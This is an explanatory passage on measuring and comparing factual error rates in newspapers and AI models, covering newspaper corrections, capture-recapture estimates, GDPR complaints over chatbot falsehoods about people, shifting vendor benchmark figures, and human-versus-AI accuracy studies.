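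### Why newspapers corrected so little

Many sources thought the mistakes were too small to bother with. Others expected a correction to do little good, or feared that the newspaper would retaliate. Maier suggested that some didn't know whom to contact, although nearly all the newspapers printed instructions for reporting errors.

Most American editors and reporters believe a correction "always" follows a detected error, according to survey research that Maier cites. But in 2009 Andy Alexander, the *Washington Post*'s ombudsman, found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, some from 2004. He wrote that reporters and editors could neglect requests with little consequence, and that their performance reviews didn't usually cover corrections. Maier adds that journalists are reluctant to admit mistakes in public and may honestly disagree that they made one.

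That last possibility is a problem for the study, which counted every error the sources alleged. San Jose reporters had accepted only 46 percent of the objective errors that sources alleged. If half of Maier's 1,220 stories contained no real error, the newspapers would have corrected 23 of 610, or 3.8 percent. Most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong job title. But even if only one story in five had an error that was both real and worth correcting, the newspapers would have corrected only 9 percent of those stories.

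Maier doubts that newspapers should correct every error. That matters when judging how responsibly they behaved, but much less when counting errors from the corrections column, because even trivial errors are missed if they go uncorrected.

The few errors that newspapers correct may not be typical of the rest. Newswatch reports that newspapers seemed more likely to correct a story if it was on the front page, had many errors or had an especially serious one. With only 23 corrections, Maier couldn't establish this statistically. If the pattern is real, the corrections column makes errors look more serious than they usually are, as well as much rarer.

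### Why more corrections can be a good sign

A newspaper prints a correction only after someone notices an error, someone reports it, and an editor agrees to correct it. If *E* is the number of errors, *d* the share that anyone notices, *r* the share of those that reach the newspaper, and *w* the share of those that it corrects, then

$$\text{Corrections} = E \times d \times r \times w$$

Two invented newspapers show how misleading the result can be:

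| | Newspaper A | Newspaper B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a year | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Share noticed | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those reported | 10% | 30% |
| Share of those corrected | 4% | 80% |
| Corrections printed | 4 | 120 |

Newspaper B makes half as many errors as A and prints thirty times as many corrections.

The *New York Times* printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004. By then it was publishing a toll-free number and an e-mail address for readers every day. In 2007 its public editor, Clark Hoyt, counted 269 corrections of misspelled names by early August and called the misspellings a cancer that seemed to be getting worse. Jack Shafer of Slate thought the number was more likely a sign of rigour. The corrections alone can't show who was right, because the count would rise if the paper made more errors or if more of its errors were reported.

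National Public Radio provides better evidence that the number of corrections depends on policy as well as accuracy. After it adopted a stricter corrections policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years, about 24 times the old rate, and its journalism can't have become 24 times less accurate in that time.

### Estimating the errors on neither list

An audit misses errors too, but comparing the errors it found with a second list can give a rough estimate of how many it missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

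Suppose complaints about a month of stories identify 60 errors, an audit of the same stories identifies 200, and 40 errors are on both lists.

| | Found by the audit | Missed by the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Found through complaints | 40 | 20 |
| Missed by complaints | 160 | Unknown |

The complaints caught 40 of the audit's 200 errors, or 20 percent. If they caught 20 percent of all errors, the 60 errors that people complained about are a fifth of the total. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the lengths of the lists and $m$ for the number of errors on both, the estimate is

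$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 200}{40} = 300$$

The two lists contain 220 different errors between them, so about 80 are on neither.

This works only if an error on one list is no more likely than any other error to be on the second list. In practice, when readers can't detect an error, the auditor's judge often can't either. If the police give a reporter a wrong crime figure, readers have no reason to doubt it, and the police officer who judges the story will probably believe it. Suppose the stories contain another 150 errors like this. Neither list changes, so the estimate is still 300, but the true total is 450. Errors that are hard but not impossible for both readers and judges to find also make the estimate too low, but by less.

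Mistaken complaints raise the estimate instead. If 15 of the 20 complaints that the audit didn't confirm were wrong, the first list should have only 45 errors, and the estimate falls to 225. Someone therefore has to check the complaints before using them.

Maier's 130 reports can't serve as a second list, because they came from the same people who filled in the questionnaires. Published corrections would be better, but he tracked them only for stories that sources had faulted. If he had also checked the roughly 1,260 stories in which sources found no errors, and had found corrections for eight of them, the sources would have caught 23 of 31 corrected stories, or 74 percent. The estimated number of faulty stories would then rise from 1,220 to about 1,640.

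### What users report to AI companies

OpenAI tests new models on conversations that users flagged, but its description of the test in the GPT-6 Astra system card doesn't give the number of conversations. OpenAI also doesn't estimate how many false answers users leave unflagged. Without that estimate, no one can convert a count of flags into an error rate.

The newspaper figure of one in ten is a poor guide to the share of errors in AI answers that users report. Clicking a button under an answer takes less effort than calling a newsroom, so users may report a larger share of the errors they notice. But they probably notice far fewer errors than Maier's sources did, because they know less about the subject.

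Users are most likely to notice errors that cause visible trouble. Someone who is told the wrong opening hours for a museum finds out when they arrive and it's closed, but they may repeat the wrong date for a medieval battle for years. Flagged conversations will therefore contain too many of the errors that are easy to notice. The number of flags can also rise because a company makes the flag button easier to find.

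An AI company could estimate the missing errors by having graders check a random sample of all conversations and comparing their list with the users' flags. The estimate would probably be too low, because users and graders are likely to miss some of the same errors, such as an important fact that the answer leaves out.

An error in an AI answer is also harder to correct than to report. A newspaper's correction can reach many of the people who read the original story, because the same subscribers get the next issue. A false AI answer may have gone to one person privately. The company can release a better model, but someone who copied the old answer into a report last month won't know that anything has changed. To warn that person, the company would have to search stored private conversations for the false statement and contact everyone who received it. This still wouldn't help people who read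 the copied answer somewhere else.

### False statements about people

The people an AI answer describes may never see it, so they have less chance to object than the people in a newspaper story. Those in the European Union who do find a false statement can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected (the right to rectification).

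In April 2024 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb used these rules against OpenAI. Noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) explains that ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure instead of saying that it didn't know. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, arguing that it couldn't. It could block information in response to prompts such as his name, but only by blocking everything about him.

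Users would then get a refusal instead of a wrong birthday, but they would also lose any accurate information about Schrems's work.

The case has moved slowly. The Austrian regulator tried to settle it, then concluded in September 2024 that it wasn't Austria's alone to handle. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending in December 2025.

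A second complaint concerns a much more serious falsehood. Fortune (2025) reports that when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill a third. None of this had happened. In March 2025, noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian regulator on his behalf under the GDPR's accuracy rule. It wants OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model.

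Reporters at The Decoder tried ChatGPT and four other chatbots but couldn't reproduce the false story. They didn't have Holmen's full chat history, so they couldn't rule out that something he wrote earlier had influenced the answer. noyb said that ChatGPT's memory of past chats was off. It also said that the story could be reproduced from other accounts, but it hadn't shared evidence of this. Newspaper auditors don't have to reproduce an error to check it, because the printed story stays the same.

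OpenAI later updated the model so that it no longer made the claim. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, noyb argues that the false information may still be in the training data. But Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a model can generate a statement that appears nowhere in its training data. If that happened here, there is no false record to delete. Even then, noyb's worry is reasonable, because a model that generated the story once might do so again.

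Jansen also raises the more basic legal question of whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data. The answer may depend on whether the statement seems fictional or factual. Holmen's case looks strong on this point because he asked a plain factual question and the answer included details resembling his real life.

The Irish regulator now has this complaint too. noyb still listed it as pending on 24 November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

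Two complaints reveal almost nothing about how often AI models make false claims about people. Holmen found out because he asked about himself, and he might never have known if an employer had asked instead. Complaint numbers can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Brennan (2026) reports in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* that people were using AI to write complaints to the Irish regulator, which asked them to keep submissions short.

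### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

Evaluations contain mistakes of their own, and developers don't always say when they change a result. Forlini saw several figures change in the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, including the hallucination rate, which OpenAI changed from 4.2 to 2 percent and back on 3 and 4 September 2026.

OpenAI mentioned both variation between runs and fixes to make the numbers its "best estimate of available model performance". Random variation could explain why two runs differed, but not why the rates for Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol both returned to exactly their original values, since a third run would be unlikely to match the first so closely. More likely, OpenAI replaced one set of results with another and then restored the first. It hasn't explained what differed between the two sets or why it switched back.

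This is harder to judge without the number of test items, an omission Reuel and Hardy criticised. With 500 items, 4.2 percent would be 21 errors and 2 percent would be 10, a gap that could just about be chance. With 5,000, the counts would be 210 and 100, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

Other companies' scores changed too. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics, OpenAI first reported a score of 87.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, then 78, then 83. A copy of the announcement from 5 September shows 87.8 again. But some changes helped competitors. On a health test, the scores of two Claude models rose by one to two points.

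The announcement does explain one disputed figure, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had raised the score from 5.5 to 11.5 percent and later changed it back. A footnote attributes the lower score to the test's limit of 300 turns and gives 11.5 percent as the result when the model hit fewer limits, so readers can decide which figure suits their purpose. But OpenAI had given Forlini a different reason for going back to 5.5 percent, saying the higher score came from a reasoning level customers couldn't buy.

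The announcement has no revision log. The system card's log has six entries, dated 9, 22 and 29 September, but none mentions the hallucination rate. That may be because the figure that changed was in the announcement.

The log is useful but incomplete. According to its 22 September entry, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results because of a misconfiguration, but the entry doesn't include the old values or describe the misconfiguration. Readers shouldn't have to compare the launch announcement with the current card to estimate the change. Astra's HealthBench Professional score is 63.4 in the announcement and 64.7 in the card, so the correction probably raised it by about a point.

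### What a corrections log should record

Newspaper corrections often leave out details about the error. Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* (2007) describes a study in which Michael Bugeja and Jane Peterson of Iowa State University examined 600 corrections from 70 newspapers. Only 30 percent specified when the error happened. Very few explained how it happened, and almost none described how the newspaper would prevent another.

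Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the AI company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift just before a launch because developers are still changing the model, its settings or the grader. He would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score. They should also give the old and new values, the number of test items, the reason for the change, and its effect on every model in the comparison. An entry for two invented models might look like this:

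> **14 October.** We have corrected Model A's error rate from 5.0 to 4.4 percent (from 25 to 22 wrong answers out of 500) and Model B's from 9.0 to 9.2 percent (from 45 to 46). After a reader reported a wrong reference answer on 12 October, we rechecked all 500 and found three more. Because of these four mistakes, three of A's correct answers had been marked wrong and one of B's wrong answers had been marked right. The models, settings and grader are unchanged. Two people now check every new reference answer. The original results and all graded answers are still available.

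The developer in this example found the mistake that had helped Model B, but only because it rechecked every reference answer. The physics auditors mostly had not done this.

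## Comparing error rates across years, models and human writers

Journalists found a significant issue in 45 percent of AI answers about the news, and news sources found an error in 61 percent of American newspaper stories. The two audits differ in almost everything that affects an error rate, so the lower figure doesn't show that the assistants were more reliable than the newspapers. Comparisons between years or between models often have the same problem.

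### 45 percent against 61 percent

The AI audit's 45 percent leaves out minor issues, while the newspapers' 61 percent includes every mistake that a source marked, however small. Counting minor issues raises the AI figure to 81 percent, but the two figures still aren't directly comparable because the AI audit also counted missing and unsuitable links, which no newspaper questionnaire covered.

Comparing only factual errors is better. Journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20 percent of AI answers, and news sources found objective errors in 48 percent of newspaper stories. But the AI figure counts only significant problems, while the newspaper figure includes errors of every size. The appendix to the EBU study allows a closer comparison. Excluding quotations, it lists 464 answers with significant inaccuracies and another 840 with minor ones. Together they are 48 percent of the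 2,709 answers, the same share as for the newspapers.

| What counts | US newspaper stories | AI answers about the news |
|---|---|---|
| Any fault | 61% | 81% |
| Any factual inaccuracy | 48% | 48% (without quotations) |
| Significant faults only | No comparable figure | 45% |
| Significant inaccuracies only | No comparable figure | 20% (with quotations) |

Someone could use these figures to argue that AI is better than newspapers (45 against 61), worse (81 against 61) or exactly as good.

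The two 48 percent figures don't count the same kinds of error. The newspaper figure includes misquotations and wrong headlines, the two most common objective errors, but the AI figure doesn't. But journalists could mark an AI answer inaccurate for mischaracterising an event, which a newspaper audit might class as a subjective error.

Who judges the stories may matter even more. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers checked 100 newspaper articles that detection software had classified as human-written and found hallucinated claims, such as invented quotations or wrong statistics, in only five. The news sources who judged Maier and Meyer's stories had found objective errors in nearly ten times that share. Some of the gap must come from the 2025 paper's narrower definition of error, and its articles are also about 20 years newer.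 But an outsider usually can't tell that a reporter misheard a councillor. If outsiders had judged Maier and Meyer's stories, the newspapers might have looked far more accurate than the AI assistants.

The tasks also differed, because reporters had to gather new information while the assistants answered questions about events that journalists had already covered. If an assistant repeated a newspaper's mistake, a journalist who checked the answer against published reports would probably have marked it correct.

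The choice of questions also affected the AI figure. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in an average of 15 percent of answers to the six core questions that caused the least trouble, and 44 percent of answers to the six that caused the most. Neither audit adjusted for length, so longer texts had more chances to contain a problem.

### Did newspapers become less accurate?

Comparisons between newspaper audits have similar weaknesses. In 1936, Charnley's sources found errors in 46 percent of stories. When Maier published the 61 percent figure, the Neue Zürcher Zeitung concluded that American journalists had become more error-prone since Charnley's audit. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl call the rise "an alarming trend", but Stray looked at the same audits and thinks the rate has been about steady.

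The error rate has not risen steadily. It was 60 percent in Blankenburg's audit in the late 1960s, 47 percent in San Jose in 1980 and 61 percent in 2005. A straight line fitted to all eight audits rises by about 1.8 percentage points per decade. But the results are so scattered that a slope at least that steep, up or down, would appear about one time in seven even if there were no real trend.

Each audit also covered different newspapers. In the 2005 study, the best and worst papers were 15 points apart on objective errors. The rise from 46 to 61 percent is the same size, so the choice of newspapers could have produced it.

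A better test would compare the same newspaper at different times. The *San Jose Mercury News*, successor to the two papers that Tillinghast audited in 1980, was one of the 14 papers in Maier and Meyer's audit. Comparing its error rate in that audit with the 1980 figure would be more informative than using the average for all 14 papers.

The questionnaires had also changed. By 2005 they listed subjective errors, and a source who saw a box labelled "story sensationalised" might make a complaint they would not otherwise have made. Counting only Maier's objective errors reduces the rise since 1936 from 15 percentage points to two. This probably overcorrects, because Charnley's 46 percent includes errors in meaning.

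Sources may also have become more critical. Porlezza and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 63 percent of Americans said news stories were often inaccurate. People who expect mistakes may look harder for them, so the audits can't show that reporters became more careless.

### Stricter judges in Switzerland

The Swiss results suggest that the judges' expectations might affect how many errors they report. Swiss sources reported objective errors more often than American sources did, but rated them as milder and trusted their newspapers more. Porlezza and colleagues had expected the highest error rate in Italy and were surprised that the Swiss rate was higher. They warn against concluding that Swiss newspapers are less accurate than American ones.

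A difference in how strictly sources judge errors could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose a newspaper makes 100 errors with an average severity of 2.5 out of 7, and 20 of them are trivial, rated 1. Sources who overlook those 20 will report 80 errors with an average severity of 2.9, so the newspaper will seem to make fewer but more serious errors. The American results differ from the Swiss ones in much the same way, with an error rate a fifth lower (48 percent instead of 60) and an average severity of 2.8 instead of 2.5.

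The figures for headlines fit this explanation. Swiss sources complained about them almost twice as often as American sources did, but rated the errors as less serious (2.4 against 3.1). The figures for wrong names don't fit it, because Swiss sources reported them more than twice as often and also rated them as more serious. American sources are unlikely to have often overlooked a wrong name, so Swiss newspapers may really have made this mistake more often. Strictness therefore probably explains only part of the difference between the countries.

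The same doubt applies to comparisons between broadcasters in the AI audit. BBC journalists found significant accuracy problems in 25 percent of answers, compared with 20 percent across all the broadcasters. The BBC's figure includes extra questions on British news, which may have been harder. Its journalists may also have been stricter.

### Did the assistants improve?

The BBC ran its test twice, and its journalists found significant issues in 51 percent of answers from December 2024 and 37 percent of those from May and June 2025.

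| Significant issue | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The overall fall of 14 points has a margin of error of about eight points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The six-point fall in accuracy problems could be chance, and it came from only two of the assistants: Gemini, whose rate fell from 46 to 25 percent, and Copilot. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o both times, and Perplexity showed no improvement.

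Links account for some of the overall fall. In the first round, 25 answers had no direct link to a source, compared with one in the second. If nothing else was seriously wrong with those answers, adding links explains nearly half of the improvement. Links help users check an answer, but they don't make its facts more accurate.

The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, so the results may understate the progress. They may also overstate it, because the organisers chose the second set of questions further in advance, which left fewer about breaking news, a known weakness of the assistants. The assistants probably improved, but the 14 points are not a reliable measure of how much.

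By 16 October 2025, before the EBU announced its results, ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still repeated the 45 percent figure the following July, when the answers were more than a year old. The figure remains useful as a record of the answers people got in 2025, but it is very weak evidence about current assistants.

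Developers can test new models much faster, but they also change their tests. OpenAI's first claim-level error rate for GPT-5 Thinking was 4.5 percent, and the press figure for GPT-5.2 Thinking was 0.8 percent, an apparent reduction of 82 percent in four months. But if the press figure of 1.1 percent for GPT-5 Thinking on the newer test is right, the reduction on that test was 27 percent, and most of the apparent progress came from changing the test.

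A developer can avoid this problem by running the old model on the new test, with the same grader and settings. If the old model is no longer available, the developer can at least use the new grader on that model's saved answers, as long as the new model answers the same questions. OpenAI has since switched its tests from typical conversations to flagged ones, so readers can't treat the rates in successive system cards as one trend.

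Asking each question only once is risky too. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. As the title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* suggests, the answers could change from one day to the next, so a test on a single day might make a chatbot look better or worse than it usually is. Daily repetition solves this problem, but it doesn't add new questions. Over ten weeks, each chatbot would give 1,540 answers to the same 22 questions.

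### Wikipedia against Britannica

A fair comparison between human and AI writing needs the same subjects, the same judges and the same rules. The journal *Nature* tried this with two human-written encyclopedias. *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (Giles, 2005) compared science articles from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, with articles from the *Encyclopædia Britannica* website.

*Nature*'s news staff sent independent experts pairs of articles on 50 subjects, one from Wikipedia and one from Britannica, without telling them which was which. The experts looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements. They returned 42 usable reviews, from which the staff counted 162 faults in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per article. *Nature* ran the results under a headline stating that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica in accuracy.

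Britannica demanded a retraction. Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) points out that Wikipedia had a third more faults, which is hardly close. It also attacks the method:

- One reviewer received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, then reported omissions that the rest of the article covered.
- The text on one chemical reaction combined passages from two articles with a linking clause that Britannica hadn't written.
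- *Nature* didn't check the reviewers' claims. One reviewer wanted "Crotona" for an Italian town that Britannica had correctly called Crotone.
- The count treated minor and major errors alike, and included differences of opinion about what belongs in an encyclopedia.

In its reply, Nature (2006) said it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias to keep the lengths comparable. It agreed that some of the reviewers' criticisms might be wrong, but argued that this applied equally to both encyclopedias because the reviewers didn't know which one they were reading. It noted that Britannica had disputed less than half of the criticisms.

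*Nature*'s point about blinding is a good one, but it applies better to the difference between the two totals than to their ratio. Suppose the reviewers wrongly reported 50 faults in each encyclopedia. The true totals would be 112 for Wikipedia and 73 for Britannica. The difference would still be 39, but Wikipedia would have 53 percent more faults than Britannica, not 32 percent. Impartial mistakes of this kind, like false alarms from an AI grader, make two sources look more alike than they are, which matters when the headline is that one comes close to the other.

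Even with blinding, reviewers also can't judge an article's omissions when they see only an excerpt. Cutting an article to match another's length may make the number of errors easier to compare, but it would have been better to send complete articles and report the number of faults alongside the length.

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok and launched by Elon Musk's company xAI in late 2025, offers a chance to repeat the experiment. Trinity College Dublin describes a comparison of nearly 18,000 Wikipedia pages with their Grokipedia versions. Many were similar, but a substantial minority differed in style, sourcing and political leaning. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four AI models judge the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. Neither project was designed to count factual errors. Experts could do that using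 *Nature*'s three categories, without knowing which encyclopedia each article came from, and preferably with a second expert checking each complaint.

### Human and AI writing before the same judges

Researchers have made smaller comparisons of this kind, and the results depend heavily on the task. In the study of American newspapers, the researchers also checked 100 articles that the software had labelled AI-generated. They found hallucinated claims in 41 of them, compared with five of the articles it had labelled human-written.

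That gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the articles weren't matched pairs on the same events. AI use varies between newspapers and subjects, so the AI-labelled articles may have come from places with less editing. The result is good evidence that readers should be wary of AI-labelled articles, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a careful newsroom gave a reporter and an AI model the same notes.

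AI models did better than humans in a comparison of peer reviews of research papers. *Sem-Detect* (2026) reports an average of 0.32 hallucinated claims per human review, compared with 0.03 to 0.17 per AI review, depending on the model. This is possibly because the models made safer, more superficial comments. A reviewer who writes that a paper needs more experiments is unlikely to misstate anything, but that comment is much less useful than a specific objection to an equation. A fair comparison should therefore count useful correct points as well as errors.

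The medical studies have better designs because a clinician and an AI can summarise the same patient's records. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records. The AI summary had the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases. The raters identified 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and seem to have found 12 in the clinicians' summaries. One AI summary gave worsening diabetes as the reason a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication, but according to the record, the doctor increased it because the patient tolerated the lower dose.

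*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) compared two summaries of each of 99 emergency visits, one written by a physician and one by an AI model. Emergency physicians judged both without knowing which was which. Each summary was a single sentence, so the physician and the model had about the same opportunity to make errors.

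*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* scored clinicians' and AI summaries of newborns' hospital stays against the full patient record. It separated errors into omissions, statements the record didn't support, and statements that contradicted it. These categories work equally well for human and AI writing. But the grader was an AI model, and the comparison would be unfair if that model preferred AI prose.

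Human judges may also have preferences, so they shouldn't know who wrote each text. Fortunately, most people are bad at telling AI writing from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of the research, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57 percent of AI texts and 64 percent of human ones, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance.

Errors can reveal whether a person or an AI wrote a text, though. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers associated bad grammar and missing words with human authors, and a lack of mistakes with AI. A judge who believes this may check a clumsy text more carefully than a polished one. Researchers could reduce the problem by correcting the grammar and layout of both texts beforehand, without changing names, numbers or quotations.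 They should also ask each judge to guess the author afterwards and check whether the results differ when the guesses were right.

### Is human error the right standard?

Human error rates show how much error institutions already tolerate. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI research. In 60 randomly selected papers, people confirmed 263 of the mistakes it flagged, or 4.4 per paper, and considered 86 of them substantive. In a separate test, the checker found only 60 percent of the mistakes researchers had planted. If it missed genuine mistakes equally often, the papers contained about seven each. Scientists rely on such papers anyway, so it would be odd to reject an AI summary over one small mistake.

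People also tend to underestimate human error. MediaShift (2011) describes journalists reacting to newspaper audit results with disbelief and excuses such as "those aren't real errors". Without a human rate for comparison, an AI error rate of 5 percent can sound much worse than what people already accept.

The right human error rate to compare with an AI's depends on what people would use instead of AI, which for many is a search engine. National Public Radio (NPR) and the company NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots handled the questions better than the search engines, though Huo (2026) reports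 in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that AI summaries above search results fared worse. For these questions, switching from a search engine to a chatbot would probably have helped, even though chatbots make mistakes.

Good figures on human writers' error rates are scarce. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) notes that little research directly addresses human factual errors, and uses newspaper corrections to study them. It treats the corrected errors as representative, which is doubtful because Maier found that newspapers had corrected only about 2 percent of the stories with objective errors.

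Equal error rates wouldn't mean equal consequences either. Suppose 1,000 people each read one of ten newspapers to find the date of a local election, and each newspaper has a 10 percent chance of getting it wrong. On average, 100 people will see a wrong date, but most of the newspapers will usually have the right one, so someone is likely to notice. Now suppose all 1,000 ask a chatbot that has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and gives everyone the same answer. The average falls to 50, but one time in 20 all 1,000 people will get a wrong date, with no other version to make them suspicious.

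The contrast between many newspapers making separate mistakes and one chatbot repeating the same mistake to everyone is weaker in practice. Many newspapers print the same agency reports, so they can share a mistake, and chatbots don't always give everyone the same answer. A developer can also fix an error for all future users at once. Still, an error rate alone doesn't show whether mistakes are spread among many sources or repeated by one that everybody uses.

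Newspapers and AI companies also differ in accountability. According to the EBU study, all media organisations make occasional errors but have "robust processes" for correcting them. Maier's results cast doubt on how robust those processes are, at least at American newspapers. Even so, a newspaper story usually has a named reporter and an editor whom a reader can contact. Luis Jiménez of the EBU argues, according to Advanced Television, that AI companies hide such signs of accountability from audiences. People may also blame a news organisation for an AI system's errors. In BBC research, 42 percent of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

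Human error rates are most useful for deciding whether AI should take over a particular task, and the comparison should include any checking that follows. If a hospital plans to have clinicians review AI drafts, it should compare the reviewed drafts with the summaries its clinicians write themselves. It should also count serious errors separately, because an AI system that makes half as many errors overall could still make more of the serious ones.

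### Questions to ask about an error rate

A reader with time for only one question should ask whether the same judges applied the same rules to everything in the comparison. With more time, these are worth asking too:

1. What counted as an error, and how serious did it have to be?
2. Is the rate a share of claims, answers or questions, and how long were the answers?
3. Who judged them, what evidence did the judges have, and did they know who or what had written each answer?
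4. Who chose the questions, and do they resemble the ones I would ask?
5. How many answers did nobody manage to judge, and how many questions did the model decline?
6. Which version of the product did the testers use, and can people still use it?
7. If the rate has fallen, did the testers run the old model on the new test?
8. What would I use instead, and how often is that wrong?
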